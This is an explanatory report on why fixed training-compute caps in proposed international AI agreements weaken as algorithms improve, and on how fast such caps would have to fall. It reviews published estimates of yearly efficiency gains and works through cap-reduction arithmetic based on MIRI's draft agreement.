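# Lowering compute caps over time to offset gains in algorithmic efficiency

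## Why does a fixed limit on training compute weaken over time?

A compute cap limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. Under several proposals for an international agreement on AI, states would ban training runs above a certain size, track the chips that could carry out such runs, and inspect the buildings that house them. But the size of a run is only a proxy for what the finished model can do. Researchers find better algorithms and data every year, so developers can reach the same level of ability with less computation. A fixed cap therefore permits more capable models over time. The usual proposal is to lower the cap as methods improve. It is still unclear how fast to lower it, who should decide, and whether states could agree on the reductions and enforce them.

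### What a cap counts

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Large models have hundreds of billions of these numbers or more. The work consists almost entirely of additions and multiplications, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. The number 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros, and 10^25 is ten times as much.

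The total compute used in a training run depends on how many chips a developer runs, how fast they are and for how long. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. At the same rate, roughly 10^15 useful operations per chip per second, a thousand H100s would finish in about 12 days. Both runs count the same under a cap on training compute, though some proposals also limit a cluster's speed, in FLOP per second.

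A compute cap prohibits training above it, whereas a reporting threshold allows such training but imposes duties on the developer. The best-known compute thresholds in current law are of the second kind. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk and puts extra obligations on their developers. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. An outdated reporting threshold therefore deprives regulators of information, whereas an outdated cap permits models that the parties meant to ban.

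MIRI would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can measure what a model can do until it has been trained, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Regulators can limit compute instead, because they can calculate how much a training run will use before it starts. The hardware is also hard to hide at large scale and comes from very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them.

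All of this assumes that compute predicts capability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, wrote that regulators were largely assuming that progress would come from ever larger pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, just as that approach seemed to be stalling and companies were turning to models that reason at length when they answer. Pretraining has not stalled. Curves that Anthropic's chief science officer published in December 2026 show that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, has kept falling at both Anthropic and OpenAI (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). But Caputo's underlying point still holds, that a count of operations indicates capability only for a given set of methods.

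### Two effects of better algorithms

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of improvements in training methods. In slightly simplified notation, the paper starts from p = f(b, t), where p is the performance of an AI model, b is the compute budget in operations and t is the year. Algorithmic progress means that f(b, t+1) is greater than f(b, t), so the same budget yields more performance next year than this year. The paper calls this the performance effect. The second is the access effect, in which the budget needed for a fixed level of performance shrinks and more people can afford it.

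If training compute is capped at C, the best lawful model in year t has performance f(C, t), which rises every year even though C stays fixed.

Suppose the cap C is 10^24 FLOP and training some model today would take 10^25, ten times the cap. MIRI uses a figure of a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, though it suspects the true rate is higher. At that rate, the same model would need about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP after two years and would fall below the cap early in the third year. Developers could then train it without exceeding the cap, which is the performance effect. The access effect is that developers with less hardware could also train it. Sixteen H100s would take twenty years to train this model with today's methods, but about nine months with the methods of three years later.

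Pilz and colleagues measure efficiency per dollar, so both effects in their analysis include cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Under a cap in FLOP, cheaper chips don't improve the best lawful model, because its training is limited to C operations whatever they cost. They do make it easier for newcomers to pay for C operations, or for more than the cap allows. Better algorithms improve the best lawful model and also reduce the compute newcomers need to reach a given capability.

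Between 2012 and 2019, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, by 97.7 percent. Better algorithms and hardware together cut the cost of training a classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic reported matching it for a tenth of the price.

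Without a cap, Pilz and colleagues expect the developers that spend the most to stay ahead. Efficiency gains help them too, so they reach new and possibly dangerous capabilities first, and others follow later. Governments can then address the most severe risks, at least for a time, by monitoring a few large developers. A binding cap removes the lead that comes from greater spending, leaving private knowledge of better methods as the only advantage. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. Under a cap at that level, a great many organisations could train at the legal limit, and any of them might accidentally be the first to reach a dangerous capability.

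The parties might not notice a cap weakening. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, a hard metric such as loss, which improves smoothly, from capabilities such as solving coding problems, which may emerge abruptly. An outdated cap could do no visible harm for years, until a small further gain in algorithmic efficiency made it possible to train a model under the cap with a skill that the parties had meant to prevent.

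The parties can in principle cancel the performance effect by lowering the cap C each year by just enough to hold f(C, t) constant. The access effect would remain, because each year more people would have the means to build a model that is still prohibited. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to cost more as the number of these people grows.

### From a demand to a set of numbers

The idea of a falling cap reached a wide audience in March 2023, when TIME published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky called for a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use in training, and asked governments to "move it downward over the coming years" to compensate for more efficient training. The article gives no figure for the ceiling and no procedure for lowering it.

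Later the same year, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty that would ban the development of AI systems above an agreed threshold of computing power. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, since gains in efficiency would otherwise undermine it. This would oblige states to review the threshold but not to lower it, so they could meet every year and leave it unchanged.

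Later proposals set very different caps. Koopmanschap and Barten list four that give a number. Miotti and colleagues, in a 2025 plan, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre would both ban training above 10^27 FLOP and require licences from 10^25. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues set the ban at 10^25, and MIRI at 10^24. The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest, which is equivalent to a little over six years of algorithmic progress if efficiency triples each year.

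MIRI's proposal is the most detailed of these on where to set the limit, and its numbers are the running example from here on. They come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), a draft for a coalition led by the United States and China.

| What a developer wants to do | Rule in MIRI's draft |
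|---|---|
| Train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Train a model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval; the coalition monitors the run |
| Train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Keep chips worth more than 16 H100s in one place | Only in monitored facilities |

The draft also sets a stricter limit, 10^23 FLOP, on further training of existing models. The parties can change the thresholds during negotiations or after the agreement takes effect, and Scher and colleagues keep the governing council small, at first just the United States and China, partly to make changes easier. They argue that capability would keep rising through any input the agreement left unrestricted, so the draft restricts research into better algorithms as well as compute.

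If sixteen H100s need 730 days to reach the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP, they need about a week to reach 10^22, which is enough to legally require approval. Someone with a cluster that the draft leaves uninspected could therefore complete such a run within days. MIRI concedes that clusters of this size probably cannot be monitored reliably. The sixteen-chip limit does make a run at the prohibited level take two years, which would be unprecedentedly long and might attract notice.

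### Why start below the frontier?

When MIRI chose a cap of 10^24 FLOP, some existing models had already been trained with well over that amount. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Neither was quite at the frontier. MIRI did not consider the frontier models of the day dangerous in the sense that concerned it, so the cap would have banned repeating training runs that, in MIRI's view, had done no catastrophic harm.

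The main argument for doing so is that nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a superintelligence, or an AI that can automate AI research. Developers have scaling laws, empirical formulas that predict a model's loss from its pretraining compute, but MIRI sees two obstacles to using them here. Loss means little until someone links it to real-world abilities. The formulas also hold only for fixed algorithms and fixed data quality, and an outside regulator cannot count on either staying fixed. MIRI compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake hard.

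There are two further reasons to set the limit well below the frontier. First, the frontier looked uncomfortably close to capabilities that MIRI fears. AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out that their models gave novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and there was anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up work inside the companies. Second, part of the gap allows for algorithmic progress before the agreement takes effect, which MIRI imagined would be one or two years after publication. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match a run three to nine times as large at the time of writing.

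MIRI acknowledges that a low limit would forgo large benefits if the danger turned out to begin at a much higher level of compute. A low limit also makes inspection harder, since a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far more conspicuous than one of 10^24 on a thousand. MIRI gave this difficulty little weight, apart from setting the monitoring threshold high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Even with a limit as low as 10^24, MIRI says it is gambling that methods from before the agreement cannot produce superintelligence at that scale.

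A reader of MIRI's explanation objected that policymakers would find the proposed limit outlandish, since it is ten times lower than the European threshold and a hundred times lower than the Californian one. MIRI's proposal is stricter still because it would prohibit runs too small to count as systemic risks in Europe, whereas the European and Californian thresholds only trigger duties. The objection affects the proposal's political prospects but not the safety argument. The same reader suspected that legislators had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility.

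### The 10^26 line in December 2026

Those legal thresholds are already weakening. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, in many cases considerably less. The next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relayed a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. A model can therefore be among the most capable in the world without meeting California's definition of a frontier model.

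In reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov argued that Anthropic's largest models probably did exceed the line, and guessed that one, Fable 5.0, had needed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Nesov also estimated that training methods introduced in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of about three, so a developer could now build an equally capable model with roughly 10^26 FLOP. Nesov is an outsider who inferred these figures partly from Anthropic's prices. If the figures are right, a model that was clearly above the line when Anthropic trained it would be roughly at the line if trained again today.

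It is harder to say how much of this is due to recent progress. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, but also notes that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. Some of the surprise therefore comes from those overestimates, and the 10^26 limit may have been looser from the start than anyone outside the companies realised.

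backslashN read the disclosure as very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute, because clusters too small to attract inspection might soon be enough for dangerous work, or might be already. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, which is the same unknown that led MIRI to start low. MIRI's cap is still a hundred times below the Californian line. At a threefold yearly gain, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under it in a little over four years.

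## How fast does algorithmic progress reduce the compute a model needs?

The efficiency growth rate, g, is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. MIRI's working figure of 3 matches the best-known historical study of language models, but most later estimates are higher, some much higher. In February 2026, Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI surveyed the literature in *The least understood driver of AI progress* and found error bars running from about 1.1 to 300. Some of that spread comes from poor data, and the rest arises because researchers use the same name for several different quantities.

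The most direct way to measure g is to train models with each year's methods until they reach the same ability, and then compare the compute they used. That is expensive, so most researchers use records of models that companies have already trained. Each record needs the model's release date, training compute and a capability score. But developers often keep their compute secret, and few benchmarks stay useful for long because models soon approach full marks.

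Researchers commonly estimate a rate from such records in one of two ways. Some pick a level of capability, look for models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. Usually only a handful of models qualify, so the slopes are noisy, and Ho found one that implied a 30,000-fold gain per year. Others use the whole dataset to fit a formula relating compute, time and capability. This uses far more of the evidence, but the estimated rate will be wrong if the formula is wrong.

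### Threefold a year, from 2012 to 2023

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. Each evaluation tested how well a model predicted text from one of two standard collections, Wikitext and Penn Treebank. They fitted a scaling law with extra terms for the passage of time to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. A halving time of h months corresponds to g = 2^(12/h), so eight months gives a g of about 2.8.

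The well-known estimate of an eight-month halving time is quite uncertain. An early version of the paper gave a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months, or a g between 1.8 and 5.3. In the version published later that year, Ho and colleagues kept the eight-month estimate but gave a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months, or a g between 1.5 and 64.

Ho has since also pointed out that the formula wrongly assumes every developer at a given date has equally good methods. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Ho called this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The study also covers only pretraining and stops in 2023, before companies began selling models that reason at length.

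Other evidence gives similar numbers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the eight-month halving time with two other figures. One is a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The other is an estimate of about threefold a year, based on the falling price of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. That estimate concerns the cost of running models, so it bears only indirectly on training. Ho compares two OpenAI models that used the same amount of training compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and the small open model gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Given how MMLU scores rise with compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models, this gap implies a g of 2 to 5.

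### Sixfold on a combined capability score

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) merges many benchmarks into one scale to study longer trends. It uses 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and assumes that each model has a single capability and each benchmark a single difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the score approaches 100 percent as capability rises above difficulty and zero as it falls below. Because some models were tested on several benchmarks, the scale can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. Epoch AI uses the same approach, with rescaled numbers, for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

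They then related the scores to compute. In slightly altered notation, their formula is

S = k ln F + q

where S is a model's capability score, F is its training compute and q stands for the quality of its methods and data. The constant k describes how much the score rises with more compute when nothing else changes. If q rises by Δq in a year, a developer can keep S the same while ln F falls by Δq/k. It follows that g = exp(Δq/k).

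Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share a training recipe. Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, q rose by 0.297 a year, which implies that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

Because k is in an exponential, small differences in it matter a great deal. Using the LLaMA 2 family alone gives a g of 4, while using the LLaMA 3.1 family alone gives 20. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the higher number but had no strong reason to discard it, so their overall range is 1 to 50. When they tracked the models that used the best methods at each date, regardless of capability, the central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40. The formula also assumes that better methods save the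 same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, which they had too little data to test.

### Why catching up is cheaper

The highest serious estimates cover only the compute needed to match a level of capability that developers have already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) examines how fast that requirement fell among models from 2023 to 2025. Aaron Scher, who is also first author on MIRI's draft agreement, combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with capability scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each level of capability, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached or exceeded it with less training compute than any earlier model. Scher estimates that the compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold each year, including gains from post-training, the stages after pretraining.

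Distillation is one reason such rates can be so high. A developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher, and the teacher's compute is not counted in the new model's total. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. The first developer to reach a capability can't use this method, because there is no stronger model to learn from. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their data for this reason, which probably explains part of the gap between their sixfold estimate and Scher's.

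The estimate also depends on which models are selected. A line through record-breaking models follows the most efficient developer at each date, and its slope depends heavily on how efficient the starting model was. If the first model to reach a level wasted compute, later ones will appear to have improved enormously. Still, Scher's question is the relevant one for a government worried about a capability that existing models already have, while the frontier rate is more relevant to capabilities that nobody has reached. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives the range as 3 to 60.

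After this review, Ho's best guess was that g is about 10 for training as a whole, including post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Ho noted that the guess might change from day to day.

### Loss and capability can move separately

The 2024 study measured loss, and the later ones measured benchmark scores, which can change even when loss doesn't. Kaplan explains that pretraining loss is unaffected by the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

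Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), estimated how much recent progress is not reflected in loss, using models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Among open reasoning models with equally good pretraining, ECI scores rose about 52 percent as fast as at the open frontier overall, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. The result was similar whether loss was measured on code, web pages or a mixture. If it also holds for the leading companies' closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, an estimate of g based on loss would leave out around half of recent progress.

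Estimates of progress based on benchmarks can instead be too high, because developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests without making it equally better at real work. Ho thinks this is a reason for only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, since models do generalise to some extent.

Capability measures can disagree about whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before it, a change that roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports no acceleration on an index built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because companies haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on such tasks. An estimate of g therefore depends partly on whether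 the chosen tests resemble what companies train for.

### Training old and new designs side by side

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the historical gains by experiment, whereas all the estimates so far use models that other people built for other purposes. Nearly all current language models use the Transformer, a design introduced in 2017. The team took a small modern Transformer and swapped individual components for older versions, each time measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach a set loss.

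Most of the changes reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested innovations, including the move to the Transformer itself, made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the design that Transformers displaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so combining the claims of individual papers overstates progress. The team then multiplied the 7.9 by figures from other research for innovations it had not tested: 2 for "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the model for each piece of text, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into units. The total is about 76, whereas the fitted formula of 2024 had implied a gain of about 22,000 over roughly a decade.

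Gundlach and colleagues think that scale explains most of the difference. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, up to about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run.

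They extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable training run in 2023. At that size, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers improves efficiency by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data contributes another factor of 3.7, and innovations that help equally at every scale contribute 2.6. Together, these multiply efficiency by about 3,360 from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1 times a year. The first two gains depend on scale and account for 88 percent of the total, measured in logarithms. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of progress may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware.

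This makes g hard to define as well as hard to measure. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a company that trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, inventing nothing new but using more compute each time. Its methods seem to become 63 percent more efficient annually when compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. Some of the gains that the historical studies attributed to better algorithms may therefore have come from increases in training compute, which grew about fourfold a year for notable models.

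Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the effect but doubts that it distorts AI companies' internal figures. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, and training runs grow too little in that time for the choice of an old baseline to inflate the result much. This argument supports the companies' internal figures, which outsiders mostly cannot see, more than it supports a trend fitted across eleven years.

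The largest LSTM runs in the experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the team had to extrapolate its curves by about five orders of magnitude to reach 2023, and the result is sensitive to the exact slope of the LSTM curve. The team did not test changes in training data or anything invented after 2023. Ho also observes that capabilities kept improving in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain this, and Ho thinks better data is the likelier cause.

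### How much of the gain is data?

The blogger and researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Early language models learned from barely filtered web pages. Developers now train on heavily processed and often synthetic text, chosen to suit the tasks they care about. Millidge writes that the older model Llama 2 probably beats the newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008 and recognising spam from different years, but nobody counts these as important skills. On this view, part of the measured gain comes from no longer using compute to learn things that benchmarks don't test.

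Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much of the progress in pretraining came from better model recipes and how much from better data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model, starting with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo-2, and a public collection of training text. They then trained models on different combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data or the reverse. The largest runs used 10^19 FLOP. They scored each model on ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because comparing loss would not have been fair between models trained on different text.

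Over six years, better data made training 12.0 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, in that a new design didn't need new data to be useful. If they multiply, the combined gain is about 44 times, or a g of about 1.9.

The 12-fold figure is well above the factor of 3 that Gundlach and colleagues allowed for data. Their figure came from a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. The newest dataset in that comparison showed a tenfold gain, so the two results are closer than they look. Part of the remaining gap is probably due to Patel and Han's use of benchmarks to measure the gain, since modern filters often select text that improves benchmark scores.

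Their largest run was a hundred thousand times smaller than MIRI's proposed cap, and they give two reasons why the split between data and design could change with size. First, small models have little capacity and gain a lot from clean text, whereas a very large model can train on some low-quality text without much harm. Second, many design innovations keep large training runs from failing or becoming very slow. These innovations make more compute usable but save none at 10^19 FLOP, so the method captures little of their benefit. At the frontier, data may therefore matter less, and design more, than the split of 12.0 to 3.7 implies.

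### OpenAI's loss record

The newest evidence on pretraining came from OpenAI. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released measurements of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI progress largely consists of building better predictors of text, and that developers should compare them by perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next, and its logarithm is the loss.

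Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). OpenAI had measured the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, kept out of their training data. Two straight lines fitted to the results, leaving out an unreleased internal model, show log-perplexity falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

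Progress in pretraining might have sped up by that much, perhaps because AI had begun to help with the research, but gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had by most accounts failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its model known as Spud then arrived in about March 2026, almost exactly when the slope changes. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then used the larger clusters it had been unable to exploit. gw isn't certain of this explanation but considers it the null hypothesis and thinks METR should have discussed it.

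The earlier data fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The new slope looks so steep partly because the old one was nearly flat. Averaged over the whole period from 2022 to late 2026, the improvement is between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, about twice the early rate and less than a third of the recent one. If a backlog caused the jump, that average is a better guide to the underlying pace than the slope since February.

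There are also doubts about the measurements. Mowshowitz reports a concern that they may not correct for a change in OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that divides text into units, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI admits that the set of test code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely.

Capability indices show no matching break in 2026. METR researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model that predicts text better would then not necessarily score higher on an index straight away. In 2024 the opposite happened, when the ECI began rising faster while OpenAI's loss hardly changed, so either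 measure alone would have missed one of the two accelerations.

Even a perfectly measured loss curve would not yield g. Researchers usually describe loss with a formula such as

L = E + A / (mF)^α

where F is training compute and m is the efficiency gained since some reference date, so that mF is effective compute. E is the loss that no amount of training could remove, while A and α are constants fitted to data. Gundlach and colleagues measured an α of 0.093 for their Transformers, so 0.1 is a reasonable value for illustration.

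Suppose the removable part of the loss, L − E, is 1.0 at the start of a year and falls by 0.156. Under the formula, effective compute must then grow by a factor of (1/0.844)^10, or about 5.5. If the removable part starts at 0.5, the same fall requires a factor of about 42. We can't tell from the slope which starting point is closer to the truth. Effective compute also includes raw compute, so growth in raw compute must be divided out to get the efficiency gain, g. If a company's training runs became five times larger that year, g would be 1.1 in the first case and 8.4 in the second. This correction is especially important if gw's explanation is right, because part of the 2026 improvement would then be due to larger training runs.

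The formula does give one reason to take the acceleration seriously. As loss approaches E, each equal reduction takes a larger multiple of effective compute. If effective compute had grown steadily, OpenAI's curve should have flattened, but it became steeper. Research, spending or both therefore sped up, at least for a while.

### A range for g

In the comparison below, the figure for Patel and Han is the product of their two gains, and the range for the 2024 study is converted from its published interval for the halving time.

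| Estimate | Evidence | What it covers | g (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Experiments up to 10^19 FLOP, methods of 2019–2025 | Data and design, judged by easy benchmarks | About 1.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, methods of 2012–2023 | Mainly design, judged by loss | About 2.1 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Over 200 evaluations, 2012–2023 | Pretraining, judged by loss | 2.8 (1.5–64) |
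| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most capable models | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | Frontier capability, without distilled models | 6 (1–50) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most efficient methods | The same data | The best methods at each date | 9 (3–40) |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | Judgement after a survey | All training, including post-training | 10 (2–50) |
| Scher | Models of 2023–2025 | Cheapest match for an existing capability | 16–60 |

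A central range of 3 to 10 is defensible for training as a whole. The two results near 2 leave out post-training and come from experiments that were very small by current standards. The historical figure of about 3 also leaves out post-training, which has since become a major source of improvement, so it makes more sense as the bottom of the range than as the middle. The estimates of 6 to 10 include the later stages at least in part. OpenAI's loss record supports the upper half of the range, but nobody outside the company can say how strongly.

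Values outside 3 to 10 remain quite possible. Ho's 80 percent interval runs from 2 to 50, which leaves a one in five chance that the true value lies outside it. Where stronger models are available to learn from, Scher's range of 16 to 60 may better indicate how quickly other developers can reproduce what those models do. Even between 3 and 10, the estimates soon diverge. After three years, a developer would need 27 times less compute if g is 3, and 1,000 times less if g is 10.

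## How fast would a cap have to fall?

To hold capability steady, a cap has to fall as fast as methods improve. Let C(t) be the cap t years after some reference date, and suppose efficiency grows by the factor g each year. A developer who trains right at the limit then has g^t × C(t) of effective compute, meaning raw operations multiplied by the efficiency gained since the reference date. Keeping that product at its starting value, C(0), requires

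C(t) = C(0) / g^t

The cap halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months and falls by a factor of 100 in ln 100 / ln g years. The table below starts from MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP and uses four values of g. The central range for training as a whole runs from 3 to 10, and Ho and colleagues estimated 6 from combined benchmark scores. The last value, 60, is the top of the range in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which covers only capabilities that some model already has.

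| g | Cap halves every | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Reaches 10^22 FLOP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 10^23 | 10^22 | 10^21 | 2.0 years |
| 60 | 2.0 months | 1.7 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 4.6 × 10^18 | 1.1 years |

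The last column matters because sixteen H100s in an uninspected building can reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Starting with a higher cap only delays this. A cap of 10^27, the highest in the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, would fall to 10^24 after 6.3 years if g is 3, or 3.9 years if g is 6, and then follow the same path.

The formula leaves out chip speed because a faster chip performs the same operations in less time. Chips work faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, so low-precision arithmetic could have been a loophole. Scher and colleagues close it by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the operations actually performed, whichever is higher.

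The formula assumes that g is the same for training runs of every size. This is doubtful, because some of the most important past innovations save less compute in small runs, and a falling cap pushes lawful training towards small runs. The estimates by Gundlach and colleagues imply a g of 2.1 at about 10^22 FLOP and only 1.35 at 10^16. If g falls by the same proportion with each tenfold drop in compute, a hundredfold fall in the cap lowers g by about a seventh. Later cuts could therefore be only slightly gentler.

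### Capability the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out operations spent outside training, which also affect capability. It also assumes that all training operations at a given date contribute equally to capability, which they don't in practice. These two problems need different remedies.

Reinforcement learning should count towards the cap. Scher and colleagues include it, along with fine-tuning, by defining a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters. But how a run's compute is divided between stages matters as well as the total. If reinforcement learning takes up 1 percent of a run, a developer can increase it tenfold and add only 9 percent to the run's size. g therefore has to include gains from this stage, which is a reason to use 6 to 10 instead of the 3 that comes from pretraining loss. The cap would then fall faster, but reinforcement learning would not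 need a separate rule. The parties would also have to decide whether to count the compute used to generate trial answers while a model learns.

It is hard to say how much of recent progress comes from reinforcement learning because, as Epoch AI notes, companies expanded it over the same few months in which their models began to reason at length and use more compute per answer. The gains may also come in steps. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's running series of comments, observes that OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled its slope in 2024, whereas Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The writer suspects that a large expansion of reinforcement learning caused both changes. An agreement that fixed g before such a change would soon fall behind, because doubling the pace of efficiency gains squares g, turning 3 into 9.

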